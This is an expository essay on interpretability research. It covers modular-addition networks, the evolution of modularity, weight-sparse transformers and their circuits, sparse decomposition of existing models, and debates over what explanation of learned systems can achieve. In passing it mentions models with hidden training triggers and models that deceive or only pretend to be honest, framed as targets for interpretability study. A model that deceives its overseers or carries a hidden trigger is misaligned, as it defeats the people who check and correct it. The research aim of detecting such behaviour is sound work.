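An attribution graph resembles a trace, the record of every step in one run of a program, rather than source code. A trace of late_fee for a book 40 days late would show the multiplication and the limit of 5 pounds. It would not show what the function does with −3 days, and a reader might not realise that the limit applies only to large fees. Even with more traces, the reader could only guess the general rule. The formula cos(w(a + b − c)) is closer to source code because it covers every pair.

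### The adders and Claude on the four tests

Researchers can name the parts of the adding networks about as well as programmers can name the parts of ordinary software. They can describe most units by a frequency and a preferred angle, and anyone can check this description against the weights. These names are less informative than "late_fee", though, because they describe what a unit computes but not why it has that frequency. In Claude, researchers can label parts of the route from a prompt to a response, but no one has a list of what all the model's parts do.

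Predicting the adders' answers is trivial, since they nearly always give the right sum. The better evidence is that Zhong and colleagues could predict which pairs a network would get wrong with only one circle, including pairs that the complete network added correctly. For a language model, a trace explains one response, and it may or may not be a good guide to the response to a reworded prompt.

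Researchers have also edited the adders by removing frequencies and replacing most of the units with formulas, and the effects were as expected. These edits either damage a network or leave it doing the same job. Editing the weights to make a network subtract would be a harder test. In language models, edits have changed the output in chosen ways, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but researchers can't trace everything else that such an edit might affect.

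A computer can rule out wrong sums in an adder by trying all 12,769 pairs in a moment, so nobody needs to understand how the adder works. The proofs by Yip and colleagues matter because no one can try every input to a language model. They bounded the error of the adder's relu layer without running it on every pair, and the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the layer. Their standard was low, since they counted a bound as meaningful if it guaranteed that the error was smaller than the quantity itself. They could prove the bound only because they knew how the units worked together, and nobody knows this for a whole language model.

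## What makes search or training produce readable parts?

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason why complex systems, designed or not, tend to consist of parts that a person can study one at a time. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of these units into a watch.

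Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten steps in a row without a call, and he manages that about 90 per cent of the time. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he never loses more than ten steps to a call. On average he needs about 1,170 steps per watch and Tempus about 2.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. Simon's rougher calculation gave a ratio of 4,000.

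Simon argued that evolution favours Hora's method, because complex organisms can arise much faster from smaller units that are already stable. He called the resulting systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles in a room but much more slowly between rooms. Someone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms, and for a prediction over several days they need only each room's average temperature.

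A nearly decomposable system is easier to read for the same reason. But Simon also pointed out that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding, so the systems people have explained may not be typical.

His argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Training starts with a complete network and adjusts all its weights at once, and an interruption doesn't undo the progress made so far. Most simulated evolution also scores complete solutions. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts the tangled solutions it usually produces with living things, in which a piece of one protein often keeps working when biologists attach it to another. Since natural and simulated evolution both keep whatever works, the difference must come from the conditions they search under.

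### Goals that change but share sub-problems

Kashtan and Alon tested one such condition in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved four-input circuits of simple logic gates. One goal was to turn the output on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. A second goal replaced "and" with "or", so that either pair was enough.

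When the goal stayed the same, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When the goal kept switching between two alternatives, the circuits became modular, with gates in groups that had many connections inside them and few between them. Both goals require the same two exclusive-or calculations. If a circuit does these separately, only the gates that combine the results have to change when the goal switches, whereas a tangled circuit may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads the population to networks that are only a few mutations away from good solutions to both goals, and that these networks tend to be modular.

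Switching goals can also speed up evolution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces both the speedup and the modularity in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, without simulation.

But changing goals don't always have this effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations in which the target for a gene network alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other. Modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried, even when only half of the relevant genes had to respond to the changes. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in a way that preserves the sub-problems.

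A language model learns from text on many topics that share sub-problems, such as counting or matching a verb to its subject. This resembles Kashtan and Alon's condition, except that the topics are mixed together during training instead of presented one after another. Their experiment therefore gives some reason, though not a strong one, to expect reusable parts in language models.

### A cost on connections

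Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tried a simpler condition, in which the goal never changed but selection penalised connections. Animals face a similar penalty because they have to grow their nerve fibres, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them.

One experiment evolved small neural networks whose input was eight pixels, called a retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels counted as an object, as did certain slightly different patterns on the right four. The network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides, for all 256 possible patterns. In half of the runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with shorter total wiring, although wiring length affected only a quarter of the selection decisions. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

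The researchers measured modularity with Q, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. Q is calculated for the division into modules that makes this difference largest. For example, suppose six units form two groups of three, every unit is connected to the others in its group, and one connection joins the groups. Six of the seven connections, or 86 per cent, are inside a group. The share expected by chance is 50 per cent, so Q is 0.36.

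| | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right pixels in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

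To find out why the connection cost worked, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, so selecting for performance alone would not favor the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. This makes sense for the retina task, because the two sides only have to be combined at the end, and any earlier connection between them adds unnecessary cost.

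Without a connection cost, the networks did not become modular even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. The connection cost also increased modularity on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, though less than on the original task. A high Q therefore doesn't prove that each module does a separate job. In the retina task, 39 per cent of runs with the connection cost produced a pair of units that gave exactly the right answers for the left and right sides, while no run that selected for performance alone did.

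Having few connections may also make other causes of modularity more effective. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* reports this in simulated gene networks, although random disturbances to the networks' starting states had a similar effect. Thompson's search for a circuit to tell two tones apart used neither a connection cost nor changing goals, so its tangled result fits this pattern.

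### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these experiments measure structure mainly by counting connections. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the inner workings of two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Each inner unit also has an activation for every pixel, so researchers can display these activations as a picture and see what the unit does on every possible input.

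The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and a program made the next set by mutating the networks behind them. Networks started small and grew as the program occasionally added units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged a copy of the first into layers without changing its calculations, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

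In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones. Some units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has 12 layers before its output, and none seems to have this symmetry. Its units show patchy patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. In the trained network, every weight they changed distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning and usually broke its symmetry. Although both networks give the same output for every pixel, only edits to the first had effects that made sense.

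Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, meaning that it stores the same information in several separate places, and entangled, meaning that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The library's program had both problems. A repair to the original "late_fee" was not made in the second branch's copy, and raising the daily rate also raised the charge for damaged covers.

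The trained network still looked disorganised when the researchers checked for tidy features that show up only as directions across many units. They looked for such directions with a standard statistical method, and also changed many weights together in random directions. They published all the single-weight changes, not just the ones in the paper, and found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

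The cause of the difference is less clear. The two networks came from different search methods, but they also reached the picture by different routes. Among the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, then the skull, so the skull inherited a structure that already treated both sides alike. An earlier experiment used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce a particular picture without human selection, and it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters at least as much as using gradient descent. People may also have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in orderly ways, which would favour networks that are easy to edit.

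The skull network is weak evidence about large models. It learned a single picture and was trained on every pixel of it, so nothing penalised it for storing the two sides separately. A language model has to answer questions it has never seen, and reusing one method may help it do so. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on enough different skulls, perhaps trillions, would learn that skulls are symmetrical. Ordinary training can lead to a shared method, as in networks that learn modular addition, which use the same few circles for every pair of numbers.

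When the researchers asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. The model may have separate methods for adding stationery and adding birds, but a single method that sometimes receives the wrong numbers could produce the same errors, and nobody looked inside the model to check. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but as with the trained skull, correct output doesn't reveal whether the structure inside is any tidier.

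### Transformers with most weights at zero

If a penalty on connections makes small networks modular, a similar restriction might make language models easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They kept a smaller proportion as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 weights ended up nonzero.

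They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

Gao and colleagues also worked out by hand how three of the circuits worked, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about a day. One of them closes a string of text in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as units and places where the model reads or writes a number, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

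1. At the opening mark, one unit becomes active whether the mark is single or double. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second unit's value forward. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A programmer might write the circuit the same way. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. Some nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text, but others also respond to something else.

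A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Python lists are enclosed in square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The model detects every opening bracket, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats the average as the depth of the list. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model predicts two closing brackets.

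The researchers could predict the model's mistakes from the averaging step. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and with one when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict one. A simple list has one opening bracket, but an unmatched bracket in a comment before it would raise the average over 10 tokens to 0.2, so the model should wrongly predict two.

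Both errors occurred in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. These results are good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes on new kinds of input that a list of correct answers would not have suggested.

The channels in the bracket circuit still had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to find without already knowing which task to look for. In more complex tasks, several nodes often represented one concept together and also had other functions.

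Their test for extracting circuits is also open to question, because it fixes the other parts at their averages and so removes their normal variation. A stricter test would replace each part's activation with a value from unrelated text, which should make no difference if the part is irrelevant. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to satisfy. But they did show that the model performed much worse on the task when they removed a circuit and left everything else in place, so the circuits matter, even if they may not be the whole explanation. Drori, who has trained similar models, warned in a 2026 post that weight-sparse circuits may be readable without being faithful to how the model works.

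Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because the chips that run neural networks multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but can't efficiently skip zeros scattered among them. Training also leaves many units permanently inactive. So far, the researchers have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones.

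### Describing one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues started with a task and looked for the weights that perform it. This method can't show how much of the model a person could read, because most weights might not belong to any task anyone has thought of. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled non-zero weights from four models and asked whether it was possible to describe briefly when each weight matters.

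They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". Because each description is a program, a computer can test it on any text.

A good description has to cover the places where a weight matters and leave out the places where it doesn't. Suppose the model's error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the description applies brings the error down to 2.001, then the description recovers 90 per cent of the effect:

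recovery = 1 − (2.001 − 2.000) / (2.010 − 2.000) = 0.9

If restoring the weight everywhere else brings the error down only to 2.009, the places that the description leaves out account for 10 per cent of the effect:

inverse = 1 − (2.009 − 2.000) / (2.010 − 2.000) = 0.1

The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, the description "always" might pass. The weight for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0.

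A description might fit only the text that the language model saw, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each description again on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples, and a weight passed only if its average score was high enough and reliably different from that of a weight with no valid description.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
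|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the table, the two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many weights that passed the strictest test. About one in eight of Pythia-70m's weights seemed to have a clear meaning before testing on new text, but almost none of those descriptions held up.

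Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them probably have a simple role that the method missed. The descriptions mostly covered one word and its neighbours, so they could hardly express a condition like "inside a quotation", which depends on text further back. Better language models wrote better descriptions, and changing the model that wrote them moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points. Other weights have so little effect that random variation hides any pattern. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

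But some of the weights may have no short description at all, and we can't count them from this experiment. This matters most when we want to rule out a behaviour, because any weight without a description could contribute to it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zero weights are also easy to interpret, because they do nothing, and conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but could mislead, since the nonzero weights, which produce the model's output, mostly remain unexplained. The zeros still help a reader, because each one rules out a direct connection.

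A description that passes the test also explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Similarly, a note that the library's software uses a line of code only for overdue books doesn't explain how the line calculates the fee.

### Splitting up the weights of existing models

Nobody is likely to retrain the most capable models with almost all their weights at zero, so a method that works on existing models would be more useful. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added matrices, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. They found the part of the sparse model that stored the type of quotation mark, changed the stored type from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for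 a different task also worked, but the effect was weaker.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix with two sparse ones, which adds a set of units between them, instead of training a second model. Suppose four inputs each connect to four outputs with a weight of 1, so every output is the sum of the inputs. This takes 16 connections. If one unit in the middle adds up the inputs and passes the total to every output, 8 connections give the same result, and a reader can name the new unit "total". Most matrices can't be split this way exactly, so the two sparse matrices only approximate the original. The method chooses them to be most accurate on the kinds of activations the model produces.

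Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing a single matrix in several language models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Compared with other ways of finding readable units in an existing model, their method needed less than 1 per cent as much data for an equally accurate replacement, and it usually found circuits with fewer connections. Splitting the matrix exactly into two dense ones produced larger circuits, so the benefit came from having few connections and not just from adding units between the two matrices.

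They also replaced all 48 of the main matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, was 3.90. Further training of the non-zero weights reduced it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights had a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Both models are sparse, so comparing them doesn't show how much the replacement lost relative to the original GPT-2. About a third of the weights in each model are non-zero, a far larger share than in the sparsest models in Gao and colleagues' study.

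The evidence that people can read the new units is still thin. The researchers examined six of the most important units in a number-comparison task and found that four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They labeled each unit by looking at the 20 places where it was most active in a short sample of text, and ran no tests like those Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used. They also warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning, since some units interact in the next step of the calculation.

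### Does legibility have to cost capability?

The experiments so far don't support Wolfram's view that understandable systems would have to be much less powerful, but they do show drawbacks in some cases.

For the networks with eight pixels, however, penalizing connections improved both modularity and accuracy, probably because the search had fewer connections to get right. Perfectly accurate networks were also possible without the penalty, but the search often failed to find them.

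Gao and colleagues found that, among models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When they made a model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both the circuits and the predictions improved. The larger model has more places for its connections, so each unit needs to do fewer jobs. A developer can therefore keep the smaller circuits and recover some of the lost ability by training a larger model.

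The main obstacle to training sparse models is currently cost. If a dense model costs 1 million dollars to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost 100 million to 1 billion at the ratios Gao and colleagues report. Better training methods or chips designed for sparse models could reduce this, though Gao and colleagues expect dense models to keep an advantage on any hardware. Decomposing an existing model is much cheaper, but it can only reveal structure that is already there. If ordinary training has stored the same fact in ten places, decomposition may find all ten without merging them.

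All these studies also measure legibility on small tasks or single parts. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. Making the weights sparse would then only give people a very large circuit to read. They suggest a less ambitious use: building a sparse counterpart of a dense model for one narrow subject, such as when the model refuses a request or deceives someone. The dense model would keep its abilities, and researchers would do the extra work only for the behaviour they most want to understand.

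## Do learned systems need their own kind of explanation?

Gao and colleagues explained why their model fails on long nested lists by finding the part that averages the opening brackets. Someone might also ask why training produced a model that averages, whether the model ever began to learn something better, or how long a list can get before the model fails. These questions need different explanations, and researchers disagree about which are worth pursuing. Some also think that engineers' usual ways of understanding software will not be enough.

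### Parts and what they do

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, not merely as technical artefacts. They contrast this with the common practice of using a separate tool for each question about a model.

One example is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the classification would have pointed to the label, but wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures and to written words. Someone who knows about these units can predict that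 other labels will also make CLIP misclassify objects.

Biologists find mechanisms by dividing a task into smaller ones, working out which part performs each one, and sometimes rebuilding the system from their description. Chris Olah and others did all three with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They studied a circuit of about 50,000 weights in the network's early layers and concluded that it detects curves. The first units respond to small striped patches, later units combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last combine those into full curves.

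The last units might instead have recognised a few particular curved objects, so the researchers showed them artificial curves. The units responded regardless of the curves' colour or filling. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description, and it responded to the same pictures in much the same way as the original. This is strong evidence, because a wrong description would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently. But it covers only one job in the early layers, where features are simple. Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, and this example can't show that researchers will get them.

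A practical objection is that companies develop large models faster than anyone can analyze them. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one language model may apply to others. They also suggest that a slow process could be an advantage where failures are dangerous, since it would give governments time to react. The first reply depends on how similar separate models are. The second is a reason to delay using a system, but doesn't make it easier to understand.

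### What an experiment on a part can prove

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think researchers have become better at finding things inside networks than at knowing what their findings prove. They draw five principles from the history of neuroscience:

1. Treat the choice of part as a guess. A behaviour may depend on single units, on circuits, or on patterns across many units, and a method can find something interesting at the wrong level.
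2. Separate the information a network contains from the information it uses. Language models can represent grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.
3. Separate showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same in other networks and conditions, and reconsider the choice of part if little does.

What researchers find in a learned system depends on how they measure it. For example, when they replace an activation to see what changes, the result can vary with how they altered the input and scored the output.

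Experiments on birdsong show why it is hard to work out what a part does from evidence that it matters. When researchers briefly silenced one brain region in zebra finches, their singing immediately got worse, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The brief silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so its immediate effect did not reveal what the silenced region does.

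When researchers remove one part of a neural network, later parts can partly compensate. Suppose part A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later part, B, adds 1. If removing A raises B's contribution to 3, the score falls only from 4 to 3, so A appears to contribute just 1 point. Holding B at its usual activation while removing A would lower the score to 1, which would show A's full contribution but not what A computes. Researchers also can't apply a standard correction, because the amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

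Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and deriving predictions that would fail if the part did something else. In the nested-list example, if removing the bracket signal ruins the model's answers, the model might be counting open brackets or averaging them. Adding numbers to a list should weaken the signal if the model averages, but make no difference if it counts. Gao and colleagues made the lists longer and found that the model's mistakes closely followed the shrinking signal.

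Sometimes researchers need to combine experiments to learn how parts depend on one another. When a mouse prepares to move, neurons on both sides of its brain maintain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern there soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time for the movement. Together, these results show that either side can maintain the pattern and restore it in the other.

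The bracket explanation is weaker on the last principle. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, which suggests that they average too. But the dense models could fail for a different reason, and the researchers traced the circuit only in a sparse model.

Hu and colleagues do not test whether researchers who follow their principles reach more reliable conclusions. The principles are also not specific to neural networks. Jonas and Kording's list of transistors that seemed to belong to Donkey Kong shows the result of ignoring the third principle. Some of the field's basic concepts also remain unclear, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers should be continuing partners in clarifying them.

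### The recipe for making a network

It may be easier to understand how people make a network than how the finished network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can follow this code, and engineers can adapt it to other problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. Kording had earlier found, in work on the 6502 chip, that even a complete set of measurements may explain little.

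Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many trained networks have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. If each piece of knowledge excluded half of the remaining games, it would take more than 5,300 pieces to get down to a single game.

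A system that handles a large number of cases can still have a short description. For example, five cosines describe a network's scores for all 12,769 sums modulo 113. People have long tried to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success, which is better evidence that some skills have no short description. Much knowledge also consists of facts that don't follow from one another, such as the colours of tyres in Byrnes's example. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, so even ten facts about each would come to 300,000.

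This argument is about content, so it also applies to hand-built systems like Cyc. It leaves open whether the method a network uses to apply its facts has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording say a useful description would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The hand-made curve detector meets this standard for one small piece of one network, but nobody has come close to meeting it for recognising cats.

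The training code leaves out much of what determines how a particular network behaves. The same code can produce a network that recognises cats or one that recognises tumours, depending on the pictures it is trained on. The language model's 2024 trigger came from its training examples, so publishing the code would not have revealed it. Even with the same code and data, the random starting weights can make a difference, and in networks that learn modular addition they determine which frequency each unit uses. Knowing the training code is therefore more useful for predicting general patterns, as Hayek thought economists could, than for predicting one network's answer to one question.

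The recipe does suggest why a model might average brackets. An attention layer combines information from earlier positions as a weighted average, so averaging is easy for a transformer to learn. Training also reduces the total error over a large amount of Python code. If only one list in 1,000 is nested and long enough to cause trouble, a model that averages can get the other 999 right, and fixing the last one would hardly reduce the error. This would also explain why dense models fail in the same way, since they have the same kind of attention and learn from similar text.

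To test this idea, researchers could retrain the model with many more long lists and see whether it still averages. But without knowing about the averaging, they would have had trouble predicting the failure from the training code, because a transformer might track a list's depth in some other way.

### How a network developed

Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* is an interview with Naomi Saphra, who studies what happens to language models during training. She says most of her colleagues ask how a finished model works, while she asks why it works that way. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and Saphra thinks the same is true of AI and gradient descent.

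Saphra's main example is networks that classify images, which often develop units that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers changed the training to stop such units from forming, although it is natural to assume that the networks need them. Saphra compares the units to vestigial organs, which developed early and may no longer matter.

Unlike changing the training, ablation tests whether a finished network depends on a unit, not whether the task requires one. If researchers switch off a cat unit, the network may get worse because other parts have adjusted to it, even if a network could learn to recognise cats without one. Similarly, deleting "late_fee" would break the library's charge for damaged covers, although charging 2 pounds for a cover doesn't require calculating lateness. Changing the training also has a limit, since it doesn't reveal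 what the improved networks used instead.

The order in which structures and abilities appear during training can also be a clue to what causes an ability. In one type of language model, an internal structure formed just before the model quickly got better at some difficult points of grammar, but a third change could have caused both. To make coincidence less likely, Saphra compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and checks whether the structure and the ability go together across all of them. She can rarely do this with the largest models, because companies seldom release versions saved during training and release several runs even less often.

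With a general theory of training, researchers might not have to investigate every run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, believe that such a theory is emerging and call it learning mechanics. They hope it will do for research on the insides of networks what the theory of evolution did for biology. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

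Just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, researchers in learning mechanics try to predict overall quantities, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows. Their work has already helped engineers choose the step size for gradient descent. With standard settings, the best step size shrinks as a network gets wider, so a value that works for a narrow network is wrong for a wide one. Theorists worked out how to adjust the settings so that the best step size stays almost constant. Engineers can now find it on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one.

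Lillicrap and Kording doubted that the comparison with gases would work for brains. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Trained networks store particular facts too, so the same doubt applies to them. Learning mechanics partly avoids this problem by not trying to describe everything a network has learned. But Simon and colleagues accept that a theory at this level can't by itself explain what a network's features mean.

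How much a general theory can explain also depends on how similar separately trained networks are. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In those cases, the details of training can't have mattered much. Saphra, however, says that small events early in training can have effects from which a model never recovers, and that runs differ in how they handle new inputs. Both may be right, since networks could agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far the similarity extends, and that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

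Researchers could check versions of the nested-list model saved during training to see whether averaging appeared as soon as the model could close short lists, and whether a better method ever began to form. They could also repeat the training while preventing the model from averaging. If the model then learned to close lists of any length, averaging would be like the cat units, which training produced but the task didn't require. If it never learned to close nested lists, averaging may be the best a model of this size can do.

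### Is a full explanation worth aiming for?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it won't work. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind would be about a paragraph. That is less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller than the weights. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. An explanation that leaves out unusual cases is of little use for safety, because those cases are often the dangerous ones.

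Expecting an explanation to fit in a paragraph is unreasonable. No one can keep the whole Linux kernel in mind either, and programmers understand it by looking up one part at a time. The essay's examples of disappointing research are harder to dismiss. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the units that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, and those units performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

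Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many units that correlate with a characteristic such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. They report using this approach to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Their warning about unusual cases applies here too, because a pattern that usually correlates with honesty may mean something else in untested situations.

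Other researchers reject the claim that studying the inner workings of networks has produced almost nothing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, lists practical successes. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of looking inside image classifiers to find a classifier that was among the best of its time. Such examples show that looking inside networks can help engineers build better ones, but not that anyone can rule out dangerous behaviour.

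In 2025, Neel Nanda, who had helped explain how a neural network does modular addition, turned towards methods that researchers can judge by their usefulness. Simon and colleagues describe a split between a pragmatic camp, mostly interested in targeted interventions, and an ambitious camp that still wants a full explanation.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the aim of fully explaining models. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing values from a program learns only a little each time, and the overall picture may mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks a full explanation would help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, such as that it is honest or only pretending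 to be. Knowing why a safety method works also helps people predict when it will stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares an older circuit with newer ones. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are separate units of an attention layer. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. The newer sparse circuits do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and units. However, they come from models trained to be readable, which makes the comparison less direct. Gao also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has proposed.

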